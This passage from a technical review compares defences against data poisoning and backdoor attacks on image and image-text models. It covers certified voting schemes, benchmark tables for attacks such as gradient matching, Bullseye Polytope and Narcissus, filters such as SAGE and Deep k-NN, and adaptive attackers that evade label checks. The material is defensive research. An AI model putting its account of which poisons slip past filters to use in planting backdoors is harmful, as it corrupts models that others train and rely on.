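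If it holds, the way to strengthen a defence is to use a method that learns from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models with stronger image augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the number of parts could be doubled. This roughly doubled the number of changes DPA tolerated without lowering accuracy. On traffic signs, the number more than tripled. However, the models also trained for longer, with 600 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 instead of 200.

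The perfect-cluster problem suggests a larger gain for transfer learning. With ideal features and ten classes, a learner needs on the order of ten examples, so the limit on poisoned examples is a sizeable fraction of the dataset. Real features are not ideal, and the network that supplies them must be free of poison.

The conjecture concerns an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove any examples. An attacker who can only alter images within 8/255 is weaker, so a defence designed only for such attackers could exceed the limit. Indiscriminate attacks may also be harder than the conjecture implies. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture lets the attacker use different poisons for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to damage many predictions with one set. This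 objection does not apply to a targeted attack on one photograph.

### Limits on number, size and time

DPA's certificate lets the attacker change an image in any way but covers only a small number of altered images, so it fails if someone changes one pixel value by one level in 500 images. The diffusion certificate covers any number of altered images but only a tiny total change, so repainting a single image is enough to break it. A developer who accepts at most ten images from each contributor can estimate how many images an attacker could alter, but the total change is hard to estimate for data from strangers.

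A vote among separate models can also resist backdoors. Wang and Feizi note that the guarantee extends to triggered test images if the trigger does not work on models trained without poison. Some triggers, such as those of Huang and colleagues, do work on such models.

Other certificates use random samples of the training data instead of fixed parts. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) certifies bagging, which trains each model on its own random sample. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and those chances add up over many test images. Wang and colleagues compared the published CIFAR-10 results in their work on Finite Aggregation. Against 10 poisons, DPA certified more than 46% of test images, while the random methods certified less than 40%. However, they allow for a somewhat more general attacker than DPA does.

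BagFlip adds a limit on how much of each example the attacker changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes BagFlip as combining bagging with random changes to the features and labels of the training examples and to the features of the test input. This lets it certify a prediction even when the attacker has also altered part of the test input. The paper derives the certificates for both bagging and BagFlip from one general argument. BagFlip limits the number of altered features but not the size of each alteration. This limit suits a small patch, but a faint perturbation that covers a whole CIFAR-10 image alters up to 3,072 features.

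All these guarantees fail once an attacker can add poisons without limit, for example by opening more accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose a guarantee based on the attack's timing instead. They record when each example became available and assume that an attacker cannot backdate a poison. Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each period on data from the last $n$ periods and takes a vote among the latest $k$ models. An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau+n-1$ models, however many poisons it contains.

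Suppose a developer trains a new model every month on the last two months of data and classifies images by a vote of the latest 25 models. If 15 vote "fish" and 6 vote "dog" on an image, an attack lasting three months can reach four of the models. Even if all four switch from "fish" to "dog", "fish" still wins by 11 to 10. The prediction is safe from any attack of up to three months, even if every image collected in that time is poisoned. A four-month attack could reach five models and reverse the result.

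Wang and Feizi built a benchmark for this setting from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months. Each month's model has to classify the next month's headlines. News suits the method because a contributor can submit a headline but cannot choose an earlier publication date. The method does not suit images that developers download from old web addresses, because the buyer of an expired domain can swap the images long after the addresses were listed. Download dates would be reliable, but if the developer collects everything in one week, all the examples fall into the same period and the vote offers no protection.

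## The same defences under the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments with different networks, perturbation budgets and numbers of poisons, so their success rates are hard to compare. Two teams have run several defences against the same attacks: Hong and colleagues in their 2024 diffusion study, and Han and colleagues in October 2026, when they introduced SAGE. Both adapted a benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built to compare attacks.

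### How far an attack depends on its test

Schwarzschild and colleagues first re-created four attacks under roughly the conditions that their inventors had used, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the four were backdoors. CL distorts images to raise a network's error on them and then adds a patch. The hidden-trigger attack gives images without a patch nearly the same features as images with one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

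| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | CL | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Flips, crops and the usual optimiser (SGD) | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common image network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
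| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Every attack nearly failed under at least one realistic change, but no single change stopped all four. Two figures stay the same because Convex Polytope's original test already used ResNet-18 and CL's attacker already did not know the network. The targeted attacks also depended on the exact target photograph. Mirroring it cut Feature Collision's success rate to 7% and Convex Polytope's to 40%, so an attacker who wants a physical object misclassified from any angle would probably succeed less often than the published rates suggest.

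The benchmark fixes the budget, the number of poisons, the training schedule (with flips and crops) and the networks that the attacker knows. It draws the targets and base images at random with a fixed seed, so every attack gets the same ones. Most results are averages over 100 attempts. The original tests of Feature Collision used 30 attempts per experiment and those of Convex Polytope used 50, both mostly with a single pair of classes.

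Even under fixed conditions, the attacks have no stable ranking. With training from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time, far more often than Bullseye Polytope. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%, though from only 25 attempts each. The 26% is an average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. For CIFAR-10, both defence comparisons relied mainly on ResNet-18, the design on which gradient matching did best.

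Both teams also changed the benchmark. Hong and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255 because they considered attacks at 8/255 trivial to defeat. That claim is too strong, since Bullseye Polytope at 8/255 still succeeded at least 20% of the time against three of five defences in the later test by Han and colleagues. Hong and colleagues also rejected the benchmark's set of 2,500 images for transfer learning, saying it gave models only 60–70% accuracy, although Schwarzschild and colleagues had reported 75–80%. Han and colleagues must have used a larger set too, because one of their filters deleted over 9,000 images in transfer learning.

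### The diffusion study's comparison

Hong and colleagues ran each attack 100 times on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. The table shows attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets. The figures come from the March 2024 version of the study.

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | Gradient matching, from scratch | Sleeper Agent, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (93.5%) | 65% (92.3%) | 35% (92.4%) |
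| DP-SGD | 7% (93.9%) | 4% (76.0%) | 5% (74.8%) |
| Adversarial training | 96% (90.3%) | 2% (66.5%) | 6% (69.0%) |
| Friendly noise (FrieNDs) | 10% (90.2%) | 8% (87.6%) | 14% (87.4%) |
| ROE with 250 models | Not tested | 10% (70.2%) | 12% (68.6%) |
| Deep k-NN | 25% (93.7%) | 3% (86.3%) | Not tested |
| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0% (93.5%) | 9% (86.5%) | 17% (86.0%) |

Of these defences, adversarial training has the worst result against Bullseye Polytope and the best against gradient matching. Hong and colleagues suggest that the Bullseye Polytope poisons are already adversarial examples, so altering them further during training may add little. The 2% attack success rate against gradient matching comes with a 26-point loss of accuracy. At that accuracy, ordinary errors spread evenly across the classes would give a target the attacker's label nearly 4% of the time, even without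 poisoning.

For this row, Hong and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training instead of the version by Geiping and colleagues, because they were concerned about overfitting. That version trains against poisons the defender makes, and it had held Bullseye Polytope to 10% or less.

Friendly noise did at least as well as diffusion denoising in both tests where the model was trained from scratch. With friendly noise, the attack success rate was one point lower for gradient matching and three points lower for Sleeper Agent, though both differences could easily be chance with 100 runs. Accuracy was 1.1 and 1.4 points higher, respectively. Diffusion denoising was clearly better against Bullseye Polytope, where it stopped every attack and its accuracy was 3.3 points higher.

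The abstract nonetheless claims that diffusion denoising reduces attack success the most and preserves accuracy best, and *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, the June 2025 revision, repeats the claim in its abstract. In the 2024 figures, diffusion denoising reduced attack success the most only against Bullseye Polytope. Against Sleeper Agent, it let through more attacks than any other defence tested, and chance would not readily produce the gap between its 17% and DP-SGD's 5%. It did not preserve accuracy best against any of the three attacks, though DP-SGD's lead against Bullseye Polytope was only 0.4 points.

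In transfer learning, DP-SGD cut attack success from 100% to 7% with no loss of accuracy. In training from scratch, it gave similar protection but lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points, presumably because its noise does more harm when the network has not been pretrained.

Gradient matching succeeded against ROE only 10% of the time with 500 altered images, far more than ROE's certificate can cover, so a vote can resist a real attack well outside its guarantee. ROE's accuracy was about 70%, whereas Levine and Feizi got only 55.7% from 250 models. Hong and colleagues do not comment on the difference, but a better network design may explain it. They did not run ROE against Bullseye Polytope, because ROE needs 250 models trained from scratch and that attack targets transfer learning.

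### When removing more poisons protects less

Deep k-NN is the only defence in that table that picks out individual images, so it is the only one with a measurable precision and recall:

| Attack | Poisons removed, of 500 | Clean images removed | Precision | Recall | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 431 | 63 | 87% | 86% | 100% → 25% |
| Gradient matching | 31 | 464 | 6% | 6% | 65% → 3% |

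Hong and colleagues conclude that Deep k-NN fails to remove most poisons, but that is true only for gradient matching. Surprisingly, Deep k-NN protected better against gradient matching, even though it found almost none of those poisons.

The number of poisons each attack needs may be part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues found that most poisons are effective in transfer learning, while about 8% of them can be enough in training from scratch. The 69 Bullseye Polytope poisons that survived the filter could therefore still surround the target. In the gradient-matching test, 8% of the poisons would be 40 images, and removing 31 poisons could disrupt the attack if they were among those 40. Deleting 495 images at random would have caught only about five poisons, so the filter did better than chance.

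This explanation doesn't account for the accuracy, which fell from 92.3% to 86.3% after the filter had removed 1% of the data.

### SAGE against other filters

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with four other filters on targeted attacks. They used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny ImageNet, and 20 poisoned datasets for each setting. The victim used transfer learning for Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, and trained from scratch in the other tests. The cells again show attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets:

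| Attack and budget (out of 255) | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision, 8 | 15% (94.6%) | 0% (92.6%) | 0% (93.9%) | 15% (92.3%) | 0% (94.7%) | 5% (94.7%) |
| Feature Collision, 16 | 25% (94.6%) | 0% (93.9%) | 10% (94.3%) | 25% (92.6%) | 0% (94.7%) | 5% (94.5%) |
| Feature Collision, 22 | 35% (94.6%) | 0% (94.3%) | 10% (94.8%) | 35% (92.6%) | 0% (94.7%) | 20% (94.2%) |
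| Bullseye Polytope, 8 | 100% (94.6%) | 0% (93.7%) | 20% (94.7%) | 25% (91.6%) | 10% (94.7%) | 45% (94.2%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, 16 | 100% (94.6%) | 0% (93.8%) | 0% (93.9%) | 35% (92.4%) | 15% (94.6%) | 70% (93.3%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, 22 | 95% (94.6%) | 0% (94.3%) | 10% (94.8%) | 40% (92.6%) | 0% (94.7%) | 25% (95.0%) |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% (94.9%) | ≤5% (89.8%) | 10% (89.7%) | 20% (89.1%) | 10% (87.9%) | 10% (90.4%) |
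| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% (94.9%) | 5% (89.9%) | 10% (90.1%) | 40% (89.5%) | 5% (87.9%) | 15% (90.5%) |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% (94.9%) | ≤5% (90.3%) | 5% (89.9%) | 60% (88.4%) | 5% (88.1%) | 15% (91.2%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, 8, Tiny ImageNet | 30% (61.5%) | 10% (61.7%) | 20% (55.8%) | 50% (58.7%) | 30% (55.7%) | 25% (60.3%) |

With 20 trials, each successful attack changes the success rate by five percentage points, and a difference between 0% and 25% is only just statistically significant at the 5% level. Most gaps between SAGE, Deep k-NN and EPIC in a single row are therefore too small to interpret. On Tiny ImageNet, successful attacks fell from six to two with SAGE and rose from six to ten with Meta-Sift, but either change could be due to chance.

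Across the nine CIFAR-10 rows, which total 180 trials, the attacks succeeded 128 times without a defence, at most 3 times with SAGE, 9 with EPIC, 15 with Deep k-NN, 42 with Confusion Training and 59 with Meta-Sift. SAGE's lead over Deep k-NN is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over EPIC could be.

### Precision and recall against gradient matching

Han and colleagues also counted what four of the filters removed. From their averages for gradient matching at 16/255, precision and recall are:

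| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them, of 500 | Precision | Recall | Poisons expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 53.6% | 96.1% | 9 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 17.3% | 7.8% | 2 |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 5.1% | 10.1% | 10 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 0.3% | 11.9% | 202 |

EPIC deleted 40% of the training set but removed fewer than a third as many poisons as random deletion would have, so the poisoned share of the data rose from 1% to about 1.5%. Yet the attack succeeded only 5% of the time, the same as with SAGE.

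EPIC is designed to find effective poisons. In transfer learning, it removed about 9,200 images, including 75% to 96% of the poisons. Its recall was high where most poisons were effective and low where few were, as expected if it worked as intended. On this reading, the 60 poisons it caught included most of the effective ones.

But deleting any 20,000 images could also weaken the attack. Han and colleagues didn't test this by deleting the same number at random. They also don't give their EPIC settings. The 87.9% accuracy is close to what Yang and colleagues got with their strongest setting, so a milder setting might have deleted far fewer images.

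### Backdoors

For the backdoor tests, Han and colleagues replaced three of the rival filters and poisoned 500 images, or 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. They tested Wicked Oddities with three triggers: a patch (BadNets), a faint overlaid image (Blended) and a wave pattern (SIG). FLARE, one of the replacement filters, combines unusual activations from all of a network's layers, splits the dataset into two clusters and deletes the more stable cluster.

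| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% (95.2%) | 13.1% (92.8%) | 4.3% (90.2%) | 12.4% (90.5%) | 9.9% (91.5%) | 4.5% (53.6%) |
| Wicked, BadNets | 89.7% (94.7%) | 27.2% (94.9%) | 89.2% (94.7%) | 89.6% (94.3%) | 80.7% (94.8%) | 7.0% (55.1%) |
| Wicked, Blended | 93.8% (94.7%) | 46.2% (94.7%) | 93.8% (94.5%) | 56.1% (94.3%) | 56.8% (94.1%) | 10.2% (45.9%) |
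| Wicked, SIG | 93.7% (94.5%) | 34.0% (94.0%) | 93.8% (94.1%) | 76.1% (94.0%) | 76.1% (94.5%) | 7.2% (49.4%) |

These rates are more precise than those for targeted attacks, because each run tests the trigger on 9,000 images and each cell averages ten runs.

Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but did nothing against the Wicked attacks. If tested only on Narcissus, it would have seemed the best filter, apart from its five-point loss of accuracy. The paper does not explain the difference. The Narcissus trigger strongly resembles the target class, which may give its poisons unusually strong activations that form their own cluster. The Wicked attacks use ordinary triggers on images that are hard to recognise, so their poisons may be more scattered.

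FLARE suppressed all four attacks, but the resulting classifier was wrong about half the time. Such a model would give any particular wrong label to 5% or 6% of images even without a backdoor, so FLARE probably removed most of the trigger's effect along with much of what the network needed to learn.

SAGE was the only filter that lowered the success rate of every attack while losing at most 2.4 points of accuracy. With SAGE in place, the Blended trigger still worked on 46% of images, so an attacker who could try two or three inputs would probably succeed with one. Han and colleagues published no removal counts for these tests, so precision and recall can't be calculated.

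### What each filter knew

In the CIFAR-10 tests, SAGE had two confirmed poisons, which the other defences lacked. This suits the paper's aim of showing that a few confirmed poisons are valuable, but it makes the comparison a poor test of SAGE's method. SAGE's advantage might come mostly from having the two poisons rather than from how it uses them.

In the benchmark's targeted attacks, all poisons come from one class, so a defender who has confirmed two poisons can tell from their labels alone which class to search. If Deep k-NN's 186 wrong deletions in the gradient-matching test were spread evenly over the ten classes, restricting the filter to the attacked class would leave about 19 of them. Precision would rise from 17% to about 68%, higher than SAGE's, though recall would still be only 8%. A closer test would compare SAGE with a filter that uses features from an ordinary network to delete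 the images most similar to the two known poisons, but Han and colleagues did not include such a filter.

They also used Meta-Sift in a way it wasn't designed for, deleting the 1,000 images at the bottom of its ranking instead of keeping the top as a verified set. A ranking can be reliable at the top without concentrating the poisons at the bottom, and deleting 1,000 images when there are 500 poisons limits precision to 50%. Meta-Sift's poor results are therefore weak evidence about its intended use. Similarly, Qi and colleagues built Confusion Training for backdoors, so Bullseye Polytope's 70% success against it is no evidence that Confusion Training fails against backdoors.

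Each team chose the settings for the defences that competed with its own. This can affect the results even if unintentional, because inventors know how to tune their own method and may run the others with default settings. But a defence doesn't always do worse in a competitor's tests. Against gradient matching at 16/255, friendly noise did worse in the diffusion study (8% attack success and 87.6% accuracy) than in its inventors' tests (0% and 91.5%). Against Bullseye Polytope, it did much better in the diffusion study (10% and 90.2%) than in its inventors' tests (35% and 79.4%).

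### One filter in both tests

Deep k-NN is the only defence that both teams tested, so it offers a check on whether their results agree. Both used 500 poisons and a budget of 16/255:

| | 2024 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, $k$ | 500 | 5,000 |
| Runs | 100 | 20 |
| Bullseye Polytope: poisons removed | 431 | 176 |
| Bullseye Polytope: attack success | 100% → 25% | 100% → 0% |
| Gradient matching: poisons removed | 31 | 39 |
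| Gradient matching: attack success | 65% → 3% | 95% → 10% |

The results broadly agree for gradient matching but not for Bullseye Polytope. Han and colleagues removed less than half as many poisons as Hong and colleagues, leaving about 324 in the data, yet saw no successful attack. Hong and colleagues left only 69, but a quarter of the attacks succeeded. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 runs.

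The 2026 test had a recall of 35%, compared with 86% in the 2024 test, even though only the 2026 test followed the rule that $k$ should exceed twice the number of poisons. The filter depends on how tightly a network's features group each class, so the recall probably differed because the two teams used networks with different features. Neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this.

The disagreement also means that a reader cannot rank SAGE and diffusion denoising indirectly by comparing each with Deep k-NN, which both teams tested. Bullseye Polytope's success rate against Deep k-NN differs by 25 points between the two teams' tests, more than most of the gaps between competing defences.

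### A loss of accuracy that the filters do not explain

In both studies, the defended networks trained from scratch lost more accuracy than the deletions can explain. Deep k-NN removed 495 images in the 2024 test, and accuracy fell by six points. In the 2026 test, it removed 225 images, less than half a percent of the data, and accuracy fell by 4.8 points. By contrast, Tran and colleagues had deleted about 15% of CIFAR-10 with spectral signatures and stayed within half a point of the accuracy of a network trained on clean data. In the 2026 test, EPIC deleted 90 times as many images as Deep k-NN and ended only about two points lower.

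The most natural explanation is that the teams trained the defended networks differently from the undefended ones. If so, this might also have weakened the attack, and that effect would be wrongly attributed to the filters.

Missing augmentation would fit the accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 95.0% for ResNet-18 with flips and crops and 87.1% without. But it does not fit the lower attack success, because all four attacks that they tested grew weaker when the victim used augmentation and SGD. Leaving augmentation out should, if anything, have helped the attacker. (Gradient matching was not one of the four, so it could behave differently.)

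A shorter training run could explain both. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded against 45% of undefended networks after 200 passes over the data but only 25% after 40. However, neither paper says that the defended networks trained for less time, and Han and colleagues give 200 passes for networks trained after filtering, the same as the benchmark. For these networks, they don't mention augmentation or the benchmark's two cuts in the learning rate (the size of each training step), though they specify crops, flips and a falling learning rate for the backdoor tests. They may have left these details out or trained the networks differently. In the backdoor tests, where the same stated training settings applied to every network, all the filters except FLARE kept accuracy at about 94% against the Wicked attacks.

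A difference in training probably cannot explain all of the protection. At 22/255, Meta-Sift and Deep k-NN removed nearly the same number of gradient-matching poisons, 59 and 56, and both networks lost between five and seven points of accuracy. But the attack succeeded 60% of the time after Meta-Sift and 5% after Deep k-NN. If both networks were trained the same way, the training alone left the attack fairly strong, and Deep k-NN must have removed poisons that contributed more to the attack.

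But the Tiny ImageNet results raise doubts about that condition. SAGE deleted 187 of 100,000 images, and accuracy stayed at about 61.5%. Deep k-NN deleted 220, and accuracy fell to 55.8%, about the same as for EPIC, which had deleted 40,036. A difference of 33 images cannot lower accuracy by almost six points, so the networks within that one comparison may have been trained differently too.

Neither paper identifies a difference in training that explains both the lost accuracy and the weaker attacks. Two control experiments would help to find one. The first would train on the full poisoned dataset with exactly the recipe used after filtering, and the second would use the same recipe after deleting as many random images as the filter removed. Neither paper reports either experiment, so some of the protection that both credit to filters when models are trained from scratch may have come from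 the training itself.

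## What published evaluations leave out

Missing control experiments are one of several gaps in how researchers test defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, looked for others in 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. All but two came from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security, and the team added those two because later papers often use them for comparison. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, attacks, networks and metrics, and what the defender has to know. The review doesn't cover papers that deal only with targeted attacks.

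| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Report running time | About 5% |
| Test an adaptive attacker | 58% |
| Use MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Use the full ImageNet | About 20% |
| Report attack success | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Report clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Measure how well the attack hides | 9 of 183 papers |

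Almost none of the papers report computing cost, and fewer than half report clean accuracy. Most also do not discuss how the defence behaves when the data contain no poison, although more recent papers do so more often. The figure for adaptive attackers is higher, but it includes every paper that tests against one, however weak the attack.

The review's introduction reports that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion gives 73% as the share tested only on those datasets. The introduction's claim is more plausible, because most of the papers use three datasets.

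Abad and colleagues also say that few papers test clean-label attacks, but they give no percentage. SIG, which Qi and colleagues treated as clean-label, is nevertheless one of the five attacks that papers use most. All five were at least four years old by 2025.

### Sixteen defences at their default settings

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 of the defences themselves. They used three datasets (MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100), four network designs and five backdoor attacks. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of 100 classes. The attacker poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data in most tests, and some runs had no poison. They used the default settings from each defence's published code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

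Only one of the five attacks, Narcissus, is clean-label, and it worked only on CIFAR-100. Without a defence, it succeeded on 47% to 84% of triggered CIFAR-100 images, depending on the network, but on less than 2% of those from MNIST and ImageNet. Its inventors reported 86% on Tiny-ImageNet, so its success may depend on test conditions as much as that of the attacks Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created.

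On CIFAR-100, Narcissus succeeded about 69% of the time on average against undefended networks, whose accuracy averaged 80%. Meta-Sift and AIBD reduced attack success the most, but they left accuracy in single digits, which makes the classifier useless. The best compromise that Abad and colleagues describe came from Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. It cut attack success to about 22% but left accuracy at about 53%. Spectral signatures preserved much of the accuracy but failed to remove most of the backdoor. Three other methods, which inspect a trained model for signs of a backdoor, detected successful attacks of two label-changing kinds but missed Narcissus.

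The runs without poison supply the figure that most papers omit. This table gives the average accuracy of the four networks for six of the defences:

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | ImageNet, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | Did not finish |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
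| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

ABL, which tries to isolate poisons during training and then unlearn them, seems harmless without an attack, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.2% once the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data. For a defence like this, a developer needs to know the accuracy both with and without an attack.

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. Spectral signatures only deletes images, and Tran and colleagues kept nearly all of their accuracy with it on CIFAR-10, so the 0.1% result probably reflects unsuitable settings or a failed run. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made them underestimate several defences, though they consider it the only fair and realistic choice. Default settings are reasonable for measuring attack success, since a developer cannot tune a defence against an attack they have not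 seen. But any developer would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and change the settings, so the accuracy losses are more likely to be exaggerated.

Meta-Sift did badly on CIFAR-100 but better than any other defence on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1.5% at every poisoning rate. The ImageNet tests used only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which all change labels, so they provide no evidence about clean-label poisoning. The results on the two datasets may differ because of how much the network had already learned before it was trained on the small clean subset that Meta-Sift selects. If that subset contained 1,000 images, as in its inventors' tests, a network learning CIFAR-100 would see only ten per class, while a network already trained on ImageNet would need very little more data.

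AIBD, PDB and incompatibility clustering did not finish within 10 hours. This was evidently on ImageNet, because all three produced results on CIFAR-100. PDB was one of the two best methods on the smaller datasets, so a developer who chose it from those results might not be able to run it on a large one.

Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times for each defence. Accuracy barely changed between runs for most of them, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A success rate from a single run is therefore weak evidence, even when the test covers thousands of triggered images.

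### When a better detection score leaves a worse model

Researchers can score a detector without training a model on the filtered data, which saves a full training run per test. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, did train on the filtered data, and they used the same recipe with and without a defence, so their comparison avoids the doubt about training that affects both head-to-head studies.

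The attack tested, FLIP, is the reverse of clean-label poisoning. It leaves every image untouched and changes 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The changes are chosen so that training on them has nearly the same effect as an ordinary backdoor attack. A network trained on these labels classified 99.7% of truck photographs as deer when a faint wave pattern was added to them.

Detectors usually rank all the images by suspicion, and a common score for the ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one. Suppose 100 images include four poisons, and the defender will delete the four top-ranked images. Detector A ranks the poisons 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 60th, and detector B ranks them 5th to 8th. B has the higher AUROC, 0.96 against 0.85, because A ranks one poison so low. But the deletion removes three poisons if the defender uses A and none if the defender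 uses B.

Dey and Islam found the same problem in practice. They compared five ways of checking labels, all using features from DINOv2, an image network that its developers trained without labels. Neighbour checks work much like Deep k-NN. Prototype checks compare an image's features $f_i$ with the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$:

$$p(i)=\max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c - f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the image's given label. A high score means that another class fits the image better. The trimmed version leaves out the images farthest from each average and computes the averages again. Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities. In the table, each method deleted the same number of images, 2,728, and the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats. AUPRC is a second detection score, which gives more weight to the top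 of the ranking.

| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour count | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% | 90.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 90.6% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 91.7% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 92.0% |

A defender who chose by AUROC would pick neighbour similarity and leave more than twice as much of the attack in place as with either prototype check. AUPRC would have led to a much better choice, so part of the problem is that AUROC is the wrong score for a defender who deletes only the top-ranked examples. Dey and Islam also point to cases, such as the two prototype checks, where the method with the better AUPRC left a slightly worse model. Those gaps are about three percentage points and could be chance, since results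 varied by about 2.5 points when training was repeated after the trimmed check.

The same study put a price on SPECTRE, which FLIP's inventors recommend. Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE deletes images from every class, and Dey and Islam set the share at 20%. These averages come from three training runs each, with accuracy in brackets:

| Defence | Share of data deleted | Attack success, truck to deer | Attack success, dog to cat |
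|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.7% (89.5%) | 94.7% (89.3%) |
| SPECTRE | 20% | 1.0% (90.9%) | 51.3% (89.1%) |
| Trimmed prototype | 5–6% | 0.2% (92.2%) | 24.3% (91.9%) |

SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images to catch at least 90% of the labels changed from truck to deer, while the trimmed check deleted 69. SPECTRE takes about 2 training runs, including the network it has to train first, compared with 1.08 for the trimmed check. The trimmed check's advantage is less certain on dogs and cats, where SPECTRE became roughly competitive when Dey and Islam specified the class under attack for it.

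The trimmed check's results would probably not carry over to clean-label poisoning, because the check looks for images that fit another class better than their labelled one, and a clean-label poison belongs to its labelled class. SPECTRE's 20% deletion budget is more relevant, because a defender who cannot identify the attacked class faces the same problem whether or not the labels are correct. That similarity does not establish how many clean-label poisons the budget would catch.

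The arithmetic of AUROC applies to any attack. So does the need to retrain after filtering, because a filter's detection rate may not predict whether the attack succeeds. In the diffusion study, gradient matching mostly failed after Deep k-NN filtering, even though the filter had missed nearly all the poisons.

Dey and Islam also tested an adaptive attacker, who changed only labels that would look unsuspicious to a particular check. When the attacker targeted the prototype check, it found just 1.4% of the changed labels, while the neighbour count still found 58.5%. The prototype check had protected best against the ordinary attack but was the easiest to evade. Evasion also weakened the attack, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence. Against the adaptive attacker, finding more of the changed labels hardly reduced attack success. One check caught 45% of them and another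 28%, but attack success on the retrained models differed by only about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. These results come from CIFAR-10, one network design and one trigger.

### Losses that an average hides

A retrained model can have acceptable average accuracy and still fail on particular kinds of input. If 2% of a hospital's scans come from an older machine, and a defence lowers accuracy on those scans from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, which would count as negligible in most of the studies above.

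*Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2022) introduced a metric for how unevenly a defence affects different groups within the data, and tested several defences. Many of them improved robustness to poisoning but reduced fairness between groups. The paper recommends making the metric a standard part of evaluations.

If a few training scans come from an older machine and look different from the rest, an outlier filter may delete them along with the poisons. Peri and colleagues' results suggested that losing unusual images does little harm to accuracy, but they measured accuracy over the whole test set. If the unusual images belong mostly to one group, that average could hide the harm to that group. A developer can check for this by measuring accuracy separately for each group, if the test data record which group each example belongs to.

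### From small images to image-text models

Many current models learn from images paired with text, such as captions or questions and answers. The text takes the place of the label but need not come from a fixed set of classes. The closest equivalent of a clean-label poison is a poisoned image whose text correctly describes it.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters this kind of data before training. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to find the images and texts nearest to each example's own. An example is suspicious if its nearest images come with very different texts, if it contains an unusually common phrase, or if deleting a phrase makes its text fit better. TraceGuard ranks the examples in several ways, picks out those near the top of more than one ranking, and calculates from the data how many to delete.

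Over 19 attack configurations, the defence removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. After training on the remaining data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations, though one of those attacks had almost no effect even without the defence. On average, these results look better than most of those on small images, but they provide little evidence about clean-label poisoning. One of the 19 attacks, CBV, is clean-label according to its inventors. Another, Shadowcast, pairs images with plausible text, which is a looser requirement than a correct label.

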